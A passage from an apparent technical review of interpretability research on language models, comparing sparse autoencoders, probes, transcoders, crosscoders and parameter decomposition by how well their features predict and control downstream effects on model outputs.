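Five times the maximum activation is far above anything the feature reaches on real text. The near-perfect additivity suggests that the models did not simply break down. If they had, a second large change would probably have made things unpredictably worse. But some of the side effects might disappear at ordinary activation strengths.

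Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026), in *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, show that a feature's effect can change in kind as well as in size. They studied a feature in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B that is most active when the model says that it is only an AI. Without steering, 97% of the model's answers to three introspective questions contained such a disclaimer. When the researchers steered moderately against the feature's direction, the share fell to 61%, as the feature's label would suggest. But every answer was also in the first person plural, compared with 6% without steering. The text remained as varied and coherent as usual, so degraded output does not explain the switch. Stronger steering in either direction made the text repetitive.

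Such clear cases may be rare. The researchers screened 50 features in a small Qwen model and found no other coherent switch, partly because the model's text became repetitive before steering was strong enough to change its style.

They also tested whether the size of a change explains the damage it does. Amplifying three Gemma features together ruined 58% of the answers to ordinary requests, such as a recipe for tomato soup, while random directions of the same size ruined only 1.7%. Size alone therefore can't explain the side effects of strong steering, which also depend on its direction. Measuring the selectivity of same-sized random directions in the four-concept test would help show what share of the side effects there any large change would cause.

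### Reading concepts with probes

In the four-concept test, a side effect is a change in a probe's score, which may not change the text the model writes. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) measured both the probe's score and the model's answer in Gemma-2-9B. They told the model to answer true-or-false questions wrongly and used an existing probe for truthfulness at layer 20. They compared two groups of SAE features whose decoder directions match the probe's weights. The model's answer was also sensitive to the features in one group, but not especially to those in the other.

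Ablating 16 features from the group that mattered to both the probe and the model changed 13% of the answers. Ablating 16 that mattered only to the probe changed 6%, and ablating random features changed 1%. The probe's reading shifted more when the probe-only features were ablated (a relative shift of 0.24) than when the shared ones were (0.05). On data not used to rank the features, the difference in answers changed was smaller, at 12% for the shared features and 8.5% for the probe-only ones.

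A probe can therefore register a large change that barely affects the model's answers. It can also miss much of a change that does affect them. The problem is probably milder for Mueller and colleagues, because their probes read the last layer, after the model has finished nearly all its computation. They also checked on ordinary sentences that each probe was accurate on its own concept and no better than chance on the others, but a probe may be less reliable on activations that steering has pushed far from normal.

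Some of the changes may also be genuine consequences of steering towards a concept. Scientific writing uses the passive voice and neutral language more than most writing does, so a model that has learned this from ordinary text might shift towards both when someone steers it towards science. The artificial sentences remove this association from the test data, but they don't change what the model learned in training.

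### Clouds of logit changes

Probes reduce each effect to a few scores chosen in advance. Hoang and colleagues instead examine the change in every logit, using a method they call Feature-Effect Geometry Analysis. They ablate one feature in up to 64 contexts where it is active. Each ablation produces a vector $\Delta_i(c)$ of logit changes, one for each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Together, these vectors form the feature's effect cloud.

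They scale each vector to length one, so that only its direction matters, and call the results $v_1, \dots, v_n$. The average similarity between pairs is

$$C = \frac{1}{n(n-1)} \sum_{a \neq b} v_a \cdot v_b$$

$C$ is 1 if removing the feature always has the same effect apart from its strength. The France feature raises "Paris" in questions about capitals and "French" in questions about languages. With four contexts of each kind, 24 of the 56 ordered pairs have a similarity of 1 and the other 32 have 0, so $C$ is 0.43. If the two groups of effects pointed in opposite directions, $C$ would be −0.14.

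The method then tries to fit the cloud to several patterns in a fixed order and keeps the first that fits:

| Pattern | Main requirement |
|---|---|
| One direction | Average similarity of at least 0.80 |
| One line, in both directions | Nearly one-dimensional, with at least 15% of the effects on each side |
| Several directions | Stable groups, each with an average similarity of at least 0.70 |
| Low-dimensional | A few dimensions explain most of the directions, or most of the variation around their average |

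If none of these fits, the method checks for partial evidence of a pattern. A cloud that spreads over many dimensions counts as diffuse, and one that matches no description has "undefined" geometry. The method does not classify features with fewer than eight usable contexts.

### Features active throughout a task

The study used three SAEs for Gemma-2-2B, each with about 65,000 features: a ReLU SAE, a Top-k SAE, and a Matryoshka SAE, in which smaller parts of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activation on their own. For one set of features, the researchers created four tasks whose answers depend on the prompt. The model had to copy a word, give the label the prompt assigned to certain trigger words, complete a rule about made-up words, or translate a word in the format of earlier examples.

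Each task had 50,000 examples in 1,000 families, and the examples in a family shared a template or a set of demonstrations. A feature qualified if it was active on at least 90% of the examples, and on at least 90% of the questions in at least 90% of the families. This rules out features that respond only to particular words. Across the four tasks and three SAEs, 239 features qualified, but some were counted under two tasks. For example, four of the five copying features in the Top-k SAE were also among its nine labelling features.

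A feature could be active throughout a task without contributing to it, so Hoang and colleagues ablated each task's features together. As a control, they ablated 20 random sets of the same size, matched for how often and how strongly the features were active. The table shows the remaining accuracy in per cent on questions that the model had answered correctly, with the average for the control sets in brackets:

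| Task | ReLU | Top-k | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 95.7 (98.3) | 65.1 (95.7) | 64.3 (95.8) |
| Labelling | 76.5 (93.4) | 18.4 (93.6) | 19.9 (94.7) |
| Made-up rules | 71.3 (94.4) | 47.1 (95.7) | 17.9 (92.1) |
| Translation | 89.9 (98.7) | 72.9 (98.2) | 66.0 (97.5) |

The chosen features had a larger effect than the controls in all twelve cases, although the difference for copying in the ReLU SAE was small. These effects were measured for whole sets of features, so they don't show that every feature in a set contributes.

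Of the 239 features, only three had effects in a single direction, and another three had low-dimensional effects. The method classified 74 as diffuse and 159 as undefined.

### Features for a city's country

The other set of features came from the RAVEL questions about cities. The researchers used a learned mask, as Chaudhary and Geiger had done, to select features for changing the model's answer about a city's country. They expected more stable effects here, because facts such as the country of Paris don't depend on the prompt.

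| | ReLU | Top-k | Matryoshka |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selected by the mask | 12,900 | 2,828 | 3,654 |
| Enough usable contexts | 7,715 | 1,167 | 1,750 |
| One direction | 5 | 14 | 6 |
| One line, in both directions | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| Several directions | 0 | 11 | 1 |
| Low-dimensional | 1,078 | 424 | 530 |
| Diffuse | 1,860 | 277 | 452 |
| Undefined | 4,760 | 441 | 759 |

Low-dimensional effects were much more common than in the other set, occurring in 14% to 36% of the features with enough contexts. But at most 1.2% had effects in a single direction. Distinct groups of effects were also rare, so few features fit the simple picture of a polysemantic feature with two or three separate uses, each with its own fixed direction.

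Undefined geometry is the largest category for all three SAEs, and Hoang and colleagues don't extend their claims about the mix of patterns to these features. The finding that single directions are rare is more secure, because the undefined features also failed the test for a single direction.

Scaling every effect to the same length may make the effects look less consistent than they are. The method discards an effect only if it is practically zero, so a context where removing the feature hardly matters counts as much as one where removing it changes the answer. When the effect is weak, its direction may mostly reflect small disturbances to normalisation or to unrelated features. The calculation also weights all logits equally, including those of tokens the model would almost never choose.

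### One operation with many effects

Few of these features have the same output direction in every context, but that doesn't show they have several uses. A feature that only supports copying, as in the earlier example, affects a different word in almost every prompt. With 64 different words, the average similarity would be close to zero, and the method would probably classify the cloud as diffuse. A feature with several unrelated uses could get the same classification.

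To tell these cases apart, it would help to measure whether removing the feature lowers the logit of whichever word the prompt calls for, and whether it leaves unrelated tasks intact. The large losses of accuracy suggest that removing a whole set of features does lower that logit. As for unrelated tasks, none of the features for the four prompt-based tasks was in the set for countries, but this only compares how the researchers selected them. A copying feature could still affect factual answers without being useful for swapping one country for another.

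The study also can't show whether encoding one concept leads to having one use, because it did not require features to encode one concept. The features for the prompt-based tasks had to be active almost everywhere in a task. The mask selected features that together help to change a city's country, including about a fifth of the dictionary in the ReLU SAE. Many of those features probably don't encode a country.

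### Larger models

*Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (Duan, 2026) measured how consistent features' effects were across contexts in four models, including one with 8 billion parameters. Duan chose 300 features from each model without reference to a task or concept, excluding those that were almost never or almost always active. Duan then added each feature's decoder direction once to the activation in a mix of contexts, some that activated the feature strongly and some that did not. Consistency was the average cosine, ignoring its sign, between the logit changes in each context and the feature's average logit change.

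The table gives the range of averages for groups of 25 to 32 features, which Duan tested on new texts. The middle column shows the number of layers after the edit.

| Model | Later layers | Average cosine |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1 | 0.80–0.88 |
| GPT-2 Small | 4 | 0.54–0.61 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 13 | 0.17–0.21 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 15 | 0.20–0.22 |

If all of a feature's effects were equally large, a cosine of 0.2 with their average would mean a similarity of only about 0.04 between pairs of effects, far below the 0.80 that Hoang and colleagues require for a single direction. The low values in Gemma and Llama therefore support Hoang and colleagues' finding, and they come from features that no task had selected. Extreme steering can't explain these values, because Duan's edit adds a single decoder direction, which is small compared with the average activation length of 772 that Riegler and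 Torpmann-Hagen measured in the chat version of Gemma-2-2B.

The difference between the models may have causes besides size. Edits in the larger models were followed by far more layers, which can make their effects depend more on context. The models also had different kinds of SAE. Editing Llama close to its last layer would help separate these explanations.

### Features chosen for what they encode

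A more direct test is to select features because they respond to a concept and then see whether they control it. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) does this for names in GPT-2 Small, using the indirect object identification task. It finds layer 9 features that are much more active when a particular name is the correct answer than when it is the repeated name. Ablating such a feature makes the model less likely to predict that name, so the effect matches what the feature encodes. But the effects are small. Ablating 15 of the features together lowered the average logit gap between the right and wrong names from 3.71 to 3.33, and the model still chose correctly 98.4% of the time. Other parts of the model evidently supply the same information.

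*"Not" is Not Lost in Translation* (2026) extends this kind of test to Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3.5-9B. It ranks features by how much more active they are on negated English sentences than on affirmative ones. Steering with a layer's top ten features together could control negation in only three layers of Gemma, two of Llama and five of Qwen. Even in those layers, only a small fraction of the ten had strong control on their own.

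The models do seem to have usable directions for negation, since steering along the average difference between the two kinds of sentence worked more uniformly across the early and middle layers. The weak results for single features may therefore arise because the SAE splits negation across several features, as the low completeness in the four-concept test would suggest. A large difference in average activation also doesn't prove that a feature responds only to negation.

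Single neurons can have the same problem. In *When Is a Steerable Concept Representation Real?* (2026), when the neuron most selective for a concept was held at a high value, the output got worse and the concept did not come up. A direction spread over many neurons did steer the model. The neurons were also less selective than they first appeared. In one model, the gap between a neuron's average activation with and without its concept was about six standard deviations on the sentences used to choose the neuron, but only about two on new ones. Some of the mismatch between what a unit encodes and what it changes may therefore come from overestimating how well it encodes the concept.

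## Choosing and training features by their downstream effects

What a feature responds to often doesn't predict its downstream effects well, so researchers have tried using those effects to choose or train features. They can train an SAE in the usual way and keep only the features with useful effects, or they can include the model's later computation in the training objective.

### Input and output scores

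Arad and colleagues give each feature two scores. Both start from the 20 tokens that the feature's decoder direction promotes most, according to the logit lens.

The input score measures whether the feature is active on the tokens it promotes. The researchers collect 20 to 100 sentences that strongly activate the feature, take the token in each that activates it most, and calculate the share of those tokens that are on the list. The "primary" feature described earlier has an input score of 0.82.

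The output score measures whether amplifying the feature makes the model likely to produce a token from the list:

1. Run the model on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,".
2. Run it again, adding ten times the largest activation of any feature to the feature being tested.
3. In each run, find the listed token that the model ranks highest, and compute $P = (1 - r/|V|)\,p$, where $r$ is its rank, $p$ its probability and $|V|$ the size of the vocabulary.
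4. Subtract the first run's $P$ from the second's.

Gemma 2 has a vocabulary of about 256,000 tokens, so this formula lowers the probability of even a token ranked 1,000th by only 0.4%. The output score is therefore roughly the increase in the probability of the most likely listed token. A layer 22 feature that promotes "hair" scores 0.81, while the "primary" feature scores 0.000005.

Arad and colleagues sampled 100 features from every layer of two Gemma 2 models. Features in the first half of the layers tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and in between, both scores were low. The few features that scored high on both often promoted words that commonly follow the tokens that activate them. For example, steering with a "contact" feature made the model write "lenses".

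These results don't show that encoding one concept conflicts with having one use. The input score is high only if a feature promotes the same tokens that activate it. Suppose a feature is active just before the word "hair", whatever the current word is. It encodes one concept, "the next word is *hair*", but its input score is zero. Text rarely repeats a word immediately, so a feature that helps predict the next token should usually promote a different token from the current one.

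### Filtering features before steering

To test whether the output score helps in choosing features, Arad and colleagues steered with each sampled feature and counted how many listed tokens appeared in each generated text. The average was about 0.5 to 0.6 for all features and 1.1 to 1.4 for those with an output score of at least 0.9. Removing the same number of features at random made no difference. However, the output score and this measure of success use the same list of tokens, so some agreement is expected.

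A more independent test used AxBench, a benchmark on which SAEs had previously done poorly. A language model judges whether the steered text contains the concept, follows the instructions and reads fluently, and the combined score runs from 0 to 2. These are the results for the chat version of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE, originally reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
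| SAE, rerun without filtering | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| LoRA (training a small set of extra weights) | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

Arad and colleagues report a two- to threefold improvement relative to the first row. Relative to their own rerun, filtering multiplied the score by 1.9 at layer 20 and 1.2 at layer 31. The filtered scores also cover only the concepts whose features passed, whereas the other methods' scores cover every concept. Filtering identifies features that are likely to fail, but it doesn't supply better features for the concepts it removes.

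A high output score also doesn't show that a feature has only one use. The invented feature that raises both "Paris" and "verdict" would score well if either token became likely. In the four-concept experiment described earlier, choosing features by their effects made the changes larger but slightly less selective.

### Interpretability and steering across 90 SAEs

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) asked whether SAEs whose features are easier to describe are also better for steering. They trained 90 SAEs on three models, using five designs and six levels of sparsity. They scored each SAE's interpretability by how accurately a language model could use descriptions of the SAE's features to predict which texts would activate them. Its steering score was the average AxBench score for 100 of its features.

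Kendall's rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.30. Without ties, this is the share of SAE pairs that are in the same order in both rankings, minus the share that are in opposite orders, so the more interpretable of two SAEs was also better for steering about 65% of the time. The correlation was 0.54 among the sparsest SAEs, which had about 50 active features per token, but close to zero or negative among the least sparse. Because each score is an average over an SAE, we can't tell from these results whether the more interpretable features within one SAE steer better than the others.

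Wang and colleagues then selected features by how much amplifying them changes the model's confidence in its next token. For a distribution $p$, they define

$$C_k(p) = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j \in \text{top } k} \log p_j$$

Delta Token Confidence is $C_k$ with the feature amplified minus $C_k$ without amplification. The best results came from $k = 1$, which uses only the most likely token. If amplifying a feature raises that token's probability from 0.2 to 0.6, $C_1$ falls from 1.61 to 0.51, a change of −1.10. The researchers ranked features by the absolute size of this change, tried steering with several subsets, and kept the best subset for each SAE.

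| Features used | Gemma-2-2B | Qwen-2.5-3B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No selection | 0.133 | 0.171 | 0.142 |
| Selected by output score | 0.233 | 0.292 | 0.255 |
| Selected by Delta Token Confidence | 0.328 | 0.399 | 0.289 |

The paper reports a 52.52% improvement over the output score. That figure is the difference between the new criterion's average gain over no selection, about 128%, and the output score's, about 75%. In a direct comparison, the new criterion scored 41%, 37% and 13% higher than the output score on the three models. Part of this advantage may come from keeping the best subset after seeing how well each one steered.

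After selection, the correlation between interpretability and steering was 0.08, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.06 to 0.22. Interpretability scores are therefore little help in choosing an SAE if someone will select its features by their effects anyway. Whether selection weakened the correlation is less certain, because the intervals before selection (0.16 to 0.42) and after it overlap.

Delta Token Confidence measures how strong a feature's effect is, regardless of what concept is involved. A feature that makes the model confident about "Paris" in one prompt and "verdict" in another would rank as highly as one that always promotes words related to France. The criterion finds features with strong effects, but a person still has to work out what each feature does and whether it does only one thing.

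### Training an SAE to match the model's output

Selection can only choose among the features that training has produced. Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024), in *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, changed the training itself. They replace the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, run the remaining layers, and compare the resulting output distribution $\hat{y}$ with the model's usual distribution $y$:

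$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{e2e}} = \mathrm{KL}(\hat{y}, y) + \lambda \sum_i z_i$$

KL divergence measures how much two probability distributions differ. The model's weights stay fixed, and the loss doesn't penalize the SAE for reconstructing the activation poorly. Training therefore doesn't reward the SAE for representing parts of the activation that don't affect the output.

Matching the output leaves the SAE free to produce it by an unusual route through the later layers. In a second version, Braun and colleagues also penalise differences between the activations in each later layer and their usual values. The table compares three SAEs for layer 6 of GPT-2 Small that preserve the model's predictions about equally well:

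| Training objective | Active features per token | Features in use | Increase in the model's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reconstruct the activation | 69 | 26,000 | 0.145 |
| Match the output | 28 | 22,000 | 0.144 |
| Match the output and later layers | 37 | 15,000 | 0.125 |

Standard training evidently uses many features for details that hardly affect the output. But the SAE trained only to match the output considerably changed the activations in later layers, and training it from a different random start produced quite different features. The SAE trained to match those later activations as well as the output largely avoided both problems.

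End-to-end training took 2 to 3.5 times as long as standard training. Karvonen (2025), in *Revisiting End-To-End Sparse Autoencoder Training*, saved time by training an SAE normally and combining KL divergence with reconstruction error for only the last 25 million tokens. This removed 20% to 50% of the extra loss caused by inserting the SAE and usually matched or exceeded full end-to-end training. A very small adjustment to the SAE's weights achieved more than half of the benefit, so much of the improvement may come from correcting a simple, shared error rather than from finding better features.

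Training SAEs to preserve the model's output better did not reliably make their features easier to use for editing the model. On the RAVEL test, Karvonen's final training stage improved ReLU SAEs but made Top-k SAEs worse. SAEs trained end to end from the start scored lower than standard ones on RAVEL and showed more feature absorption, despite similar effects on the model's loss. In the earlier test on GPT-2 Small's knowledge of cities, Braun and colleagues' two kinds of SAE also did worse than ordinary neurons.

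### Why matching the output does not separate uses

The KL term, like the reconstruction term in standard training, depends on the features only through their sum, $\hat{x}$, so only the sparsity penalty distinguishes dictionaries that split the same sum into different features.

In the coloured shapes example, a dictionary can have separate features for colours and shapes, or one feature for each combination. Both dictionaries reconstruct every activation exactly, so both have zero KL divergence. The penalty is lower for the combinations, so end-to-end training learns them, just as standard training does. Matching later layers as well makes no difference, because both dictionaries already match them perfectly.

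However, the objective would discard the feature along $(2, 0, -1)$ in the network that computes $x^2$, because that feature has no effect on the output and keeping it would only add to the penalty. End-to-end training can remove features that have no downstream use, but it can't ensure that each remaining feature has only one use.

### Transcoders

A transcoder learns what a component does rather than what its activations look like. It receives an MLP's input $x$ and predicts the MLP's output $y$ from a few active features:

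$$\mathcal{L} = \big\lVert\, y - W_{\mathrm{out}}\,\mathrm{TopK}(W_{\mathrm{in}}\, x) \,\big\rVert^2$$

A feature's input weights describe what the MLP responds to, and its output weights describe what the MLP contributes in response. Together, these weights describe one step of the model's computation, but not how later layers use the result.

Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026), in *Sparse Transformer*, compared transcoders with SAEs on a small language model whose units they knew. Each MLP had 8,192 neurons, most of them easy to interpret, and only eight could be active at a time. Every MLP output was therefore a sum of eight directions from a fixed list, a structure that suits an SAE. Even so, the average cosine similarity between a neuron's output weights and the closest learned direction was 0.71 for a transcoder and 0.47 for an SAE trained on the MLP's output. The transcoder also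 did better when its sparsity didn't match the model's.

Transcoders also seem to work well on ordinary models. In *Transcoders Beat Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability*, Paulo, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) tested a transcoder with an added direct path from input to output. Its features were easier to describe than an SAE's, and inserting it into the model harmed predictions less.

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, 2026) examined 13 transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models and found that many of their features are close copies of single neurons. In late layers, features whose input and output weights both closely matched the same neuron typically accounted for around half of all activations. These features were also the most stable. When two transcoders started from different random weights, most of the features they shared were copies of neurons.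 Even in a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 recurred, which is close to the layer's 20,480 units if each neuron's positive and negative activations are counted separately.

Some of the other features do seem to encode concepts better than neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three polysemantic neurons activate in one layer. The transcoder has features specific to red that combine two to four neurons each. Transcoders also had features for about three quarters of 1,500 common two-word phrases, while almost no neurons were active mainly on one of these phrases. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure whether the model itself uses such features as units.

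### Comparing responses to small changes

A transcoder can match an MLP's output on all the data and still compute it differently. Suppose that an MLP processes the coloured shapes with separate neurons for colour and shape. On a blue square, $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ adds a vector $v_{\text{blue}}$ to the output and $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$ adds $v_{\text{square}}$. A transcoder could instead have a "blue square" feature with activation $\mathrm{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1)$ and decoder direction $v_{\text{blue}} + v_{\text{square}}$. This feature is 1 on blue squares and 0 on the other three kinds of object, so four such features, one for each kind, would reproduce the MLP's output exactly.

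The difference appears if the first coordinate rises slightly, making the object a little bluer. The MLP's output moves along $v_{\text{blue}}$ alone, but the transcoder's moves along $v_{\text{square}}$ as well. The Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, records these responses. If the two vectors are perpendicular and of length one, the Jacobians on a blue square are

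$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad J_{\mathrm{transcoder}} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}$$

Treated as lists of four numbers, they have a cosine similarity of 0.71, even though the outputs are identical.

Shabalin and Piotrowski made this comparison for Gemma 3 4B and found a similarity of only about 0.3 at layer 22. The features that copy single neurons reached the same 0.3 on their own, while all the other features together reached about 0.05. So the other features contribute little to matching how the MLP responds to small changes. The researchers didn't test whether larger interventions give the same result.

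Some methods use derivatives during training. Gradient SAEs choose which features to keep active partly by their estimated effect on the output. Jacobian SAEs learn features for an MLP's input and output together, with a penalty that encourages each output feature to depend on only a few input features. But a feature with few connections can still have several uses, and a derivative describes only small changes around one activation. For example, if an attention head already gives nearly all its weight to one position, derivatives tend to underestimate the effect of removing a feature it relies on.

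### Crosscoders and cross-layer transcoders

If the residual stream carries a concept through ten layers, ten separate SAEs may each learn a feature for it. A crosscoder instead learns one dictionary by reconstructing several layers at once, giving each feature one activation value and a separate decoder direction for every layer. In an 18-layer model, such a crosscoder had a lower loss than separate SAEs with the same total number of features, according to the review *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026). A crosscoder helps show which patterns persist from layer to layer, but persistence is not evidence of use, because the residual stream carries information forward whether or not later components use it.

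A cross-layer transcoder predicts MLP outputs instead. Its features read the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If $z_\ell$ holds the activation values of the features that read at layer $\ell$, the prediction for layer $m$ is

$$\hat{y}_m = \sum_{\ell \le m} D_{\ell \to m}\, z_\ell$$

where the columns of $D_{\ell \to m}$ are the features' decoder directions for layer $m$. Researchers can replace all the MLPs with these predictions and trace how features affect one another. For a single prompt, they can make the replacement exact by keeping the original attention patterns and normalisation and adding back the errors. But as Barez and colleagues report, when the transcoder's reconstructions replace the model's activations without such corrections, the top prediction matches the original on only about 50% of prompts.

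The objective doesn't require a feature's decoder directions to serve the same purpose. A feature could promote words about France at layer 5 and past-tense verbs at layer 9, if that helped predict both MLPs' outputs. In preliminary tests, Shabalin and Piotrowski found that the more a cross-layer transcoder feature used its connections to later layers, the less it resembled any neuron. They suggest that these connections don't reflect the original computation, but they tested only two narrow transcoders.

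### Decomposing the weights

Parameter decomposition aims to write a model's weights as a sum of parts, only a few of which the model needs on any one input. An early version, Attribution-based Parameter Decomposition, chose the parts with the largest estimated effects for each input. In *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025) made the approach more practical by learning which parts are necessary, and tested it on small models. *Decomposition of Small Transformer Models* (2025) describes a related method that reconstructs gradients instead of weights.

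The latest version is adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD, which Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, applied to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divides each weight matrix into simple pieces called subcomponents:

$$W \approx \sum_c u_c\, v_c^{\top}$$

A subcomponent reads one direction, $v_c$, and writes another, $u_c$. An auxiliary network estimates how necessary each subcomponent is at every token, from 0 to 1. Training penalises high estimates, so that as few subcomponents as possible count as necessary. It also weakens or removes the unnecessary ones in various combinations and penalises any change in the model's output. Some combinations are chosen at random, and others are found by searching for those that change the output most. Further loss terms discourage subcomponents that are necessary very often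 and keep the sum of all subcomponents close to the original weights.

Testing many combinations rules out solutions that an ordinary output-matching objective would accept. For example, a decomposition could have one piece of weights for each training text, built to produce the right output for that text. Using only the matching piece would reproduce the model's outputs on those texts perfectly without explaining anything about the model. But VPD also requires the output to stay the same when some or all of the other pieces are switched on, and in this decomposition those pieces would ruin the output.

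This seems to prevent feature splitting. The number of subcomponents in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000 when the number available varied eightfold, while transcoders used nearly all the features they were given. In the main experiment, the model needed an average of 205 subcomponents per token out of about 10,000 in use.

The reconstruction was far from perfect. When only the necessary subcomponents were active, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.94, a level the original model had reached after about 12% of its training. The supposedly unnecessary subcomponents could also do harm. A 20-step search for a damaging combination produced a KL divergence of 0.83, but 320 steps produced 40.2, meaning that the output had changed completely. Bushnaq and colleagues don't think complete robustness is desirable, because a search can exploit tiny amounts of interference that would never matter in practice,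 but they expect that much more robustness is achievable.

Even perfect robustness would not guarantee one use per subcomponent. Suppose a weight matrix reads the coloured shapes, and later components need both colour and shape. The matrix could be divided into a part that reads colour, along $(1, 0)$, and a part that reads shape, along $(0, 1)$. Every object then needs both parts. It could also be divided into parts that read along $(1, 1)$ and $(-1, 1)$. Blue squares and red circles then need only the first part, and the other two kinds of object need only the second. The unnecessary part contributes zero, so it is harmless at any strength. VPD would favour this second division because it needs fewer parts per object, yet each part supplies both colour and shape. Adding enough objects with a colour but no shape to the data could make VPD favour the first division instead, so the result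 still depends on which combinations occur.

In this example, the part that reads $(1, 1)$ responds positively to blue squares and negatively to red circles. Bushnaq and colleagues saw signs of a similar problem in some decompositions, where a subcomponent seemed to take part in two unrelated computations, depending on the sign of its input.

### Describing features chosen for their effects

Features selected or trained for their effects may be harder to describe from the texts that activate them. In late layers, where Arad and colleagues found most of the features with high output scores, the tokens that activate a feature rarely match the tokens it promotes. Someone who saw only the activating tokens of the "hair" feature might not guess its effect. To label such a feature usefully, researchers have to find out what it promotes, which requires interventions or at least the logit lens.

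Training on the output doesn't always make descriptions worse. Braun and colleagues compared about 200 features from each SAE and found that features from SAEs trained to match the output and later layers were at least as easy to describe as standard ones. For transcoders, the evidence suggests that training on the output does make descriptions worse. Bushnaq and colleagues asked a language model to pick out the one text in a set that did not activate a given unit. VPD's subcomponents did better on this test than transcoders trained on the model's output and, after the researchers discarded weak estimates of necessity, about as well as transcoders trained to reconstruct activations.

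A feature could score low on such tests because it is a poor unit, or because it is a real unit of the model's computation that has no simple description. Karvonen raises the second possibility for end-to-end SAEs, whose features might be more faithful to the model but too entangled to score well on the benchmarks.
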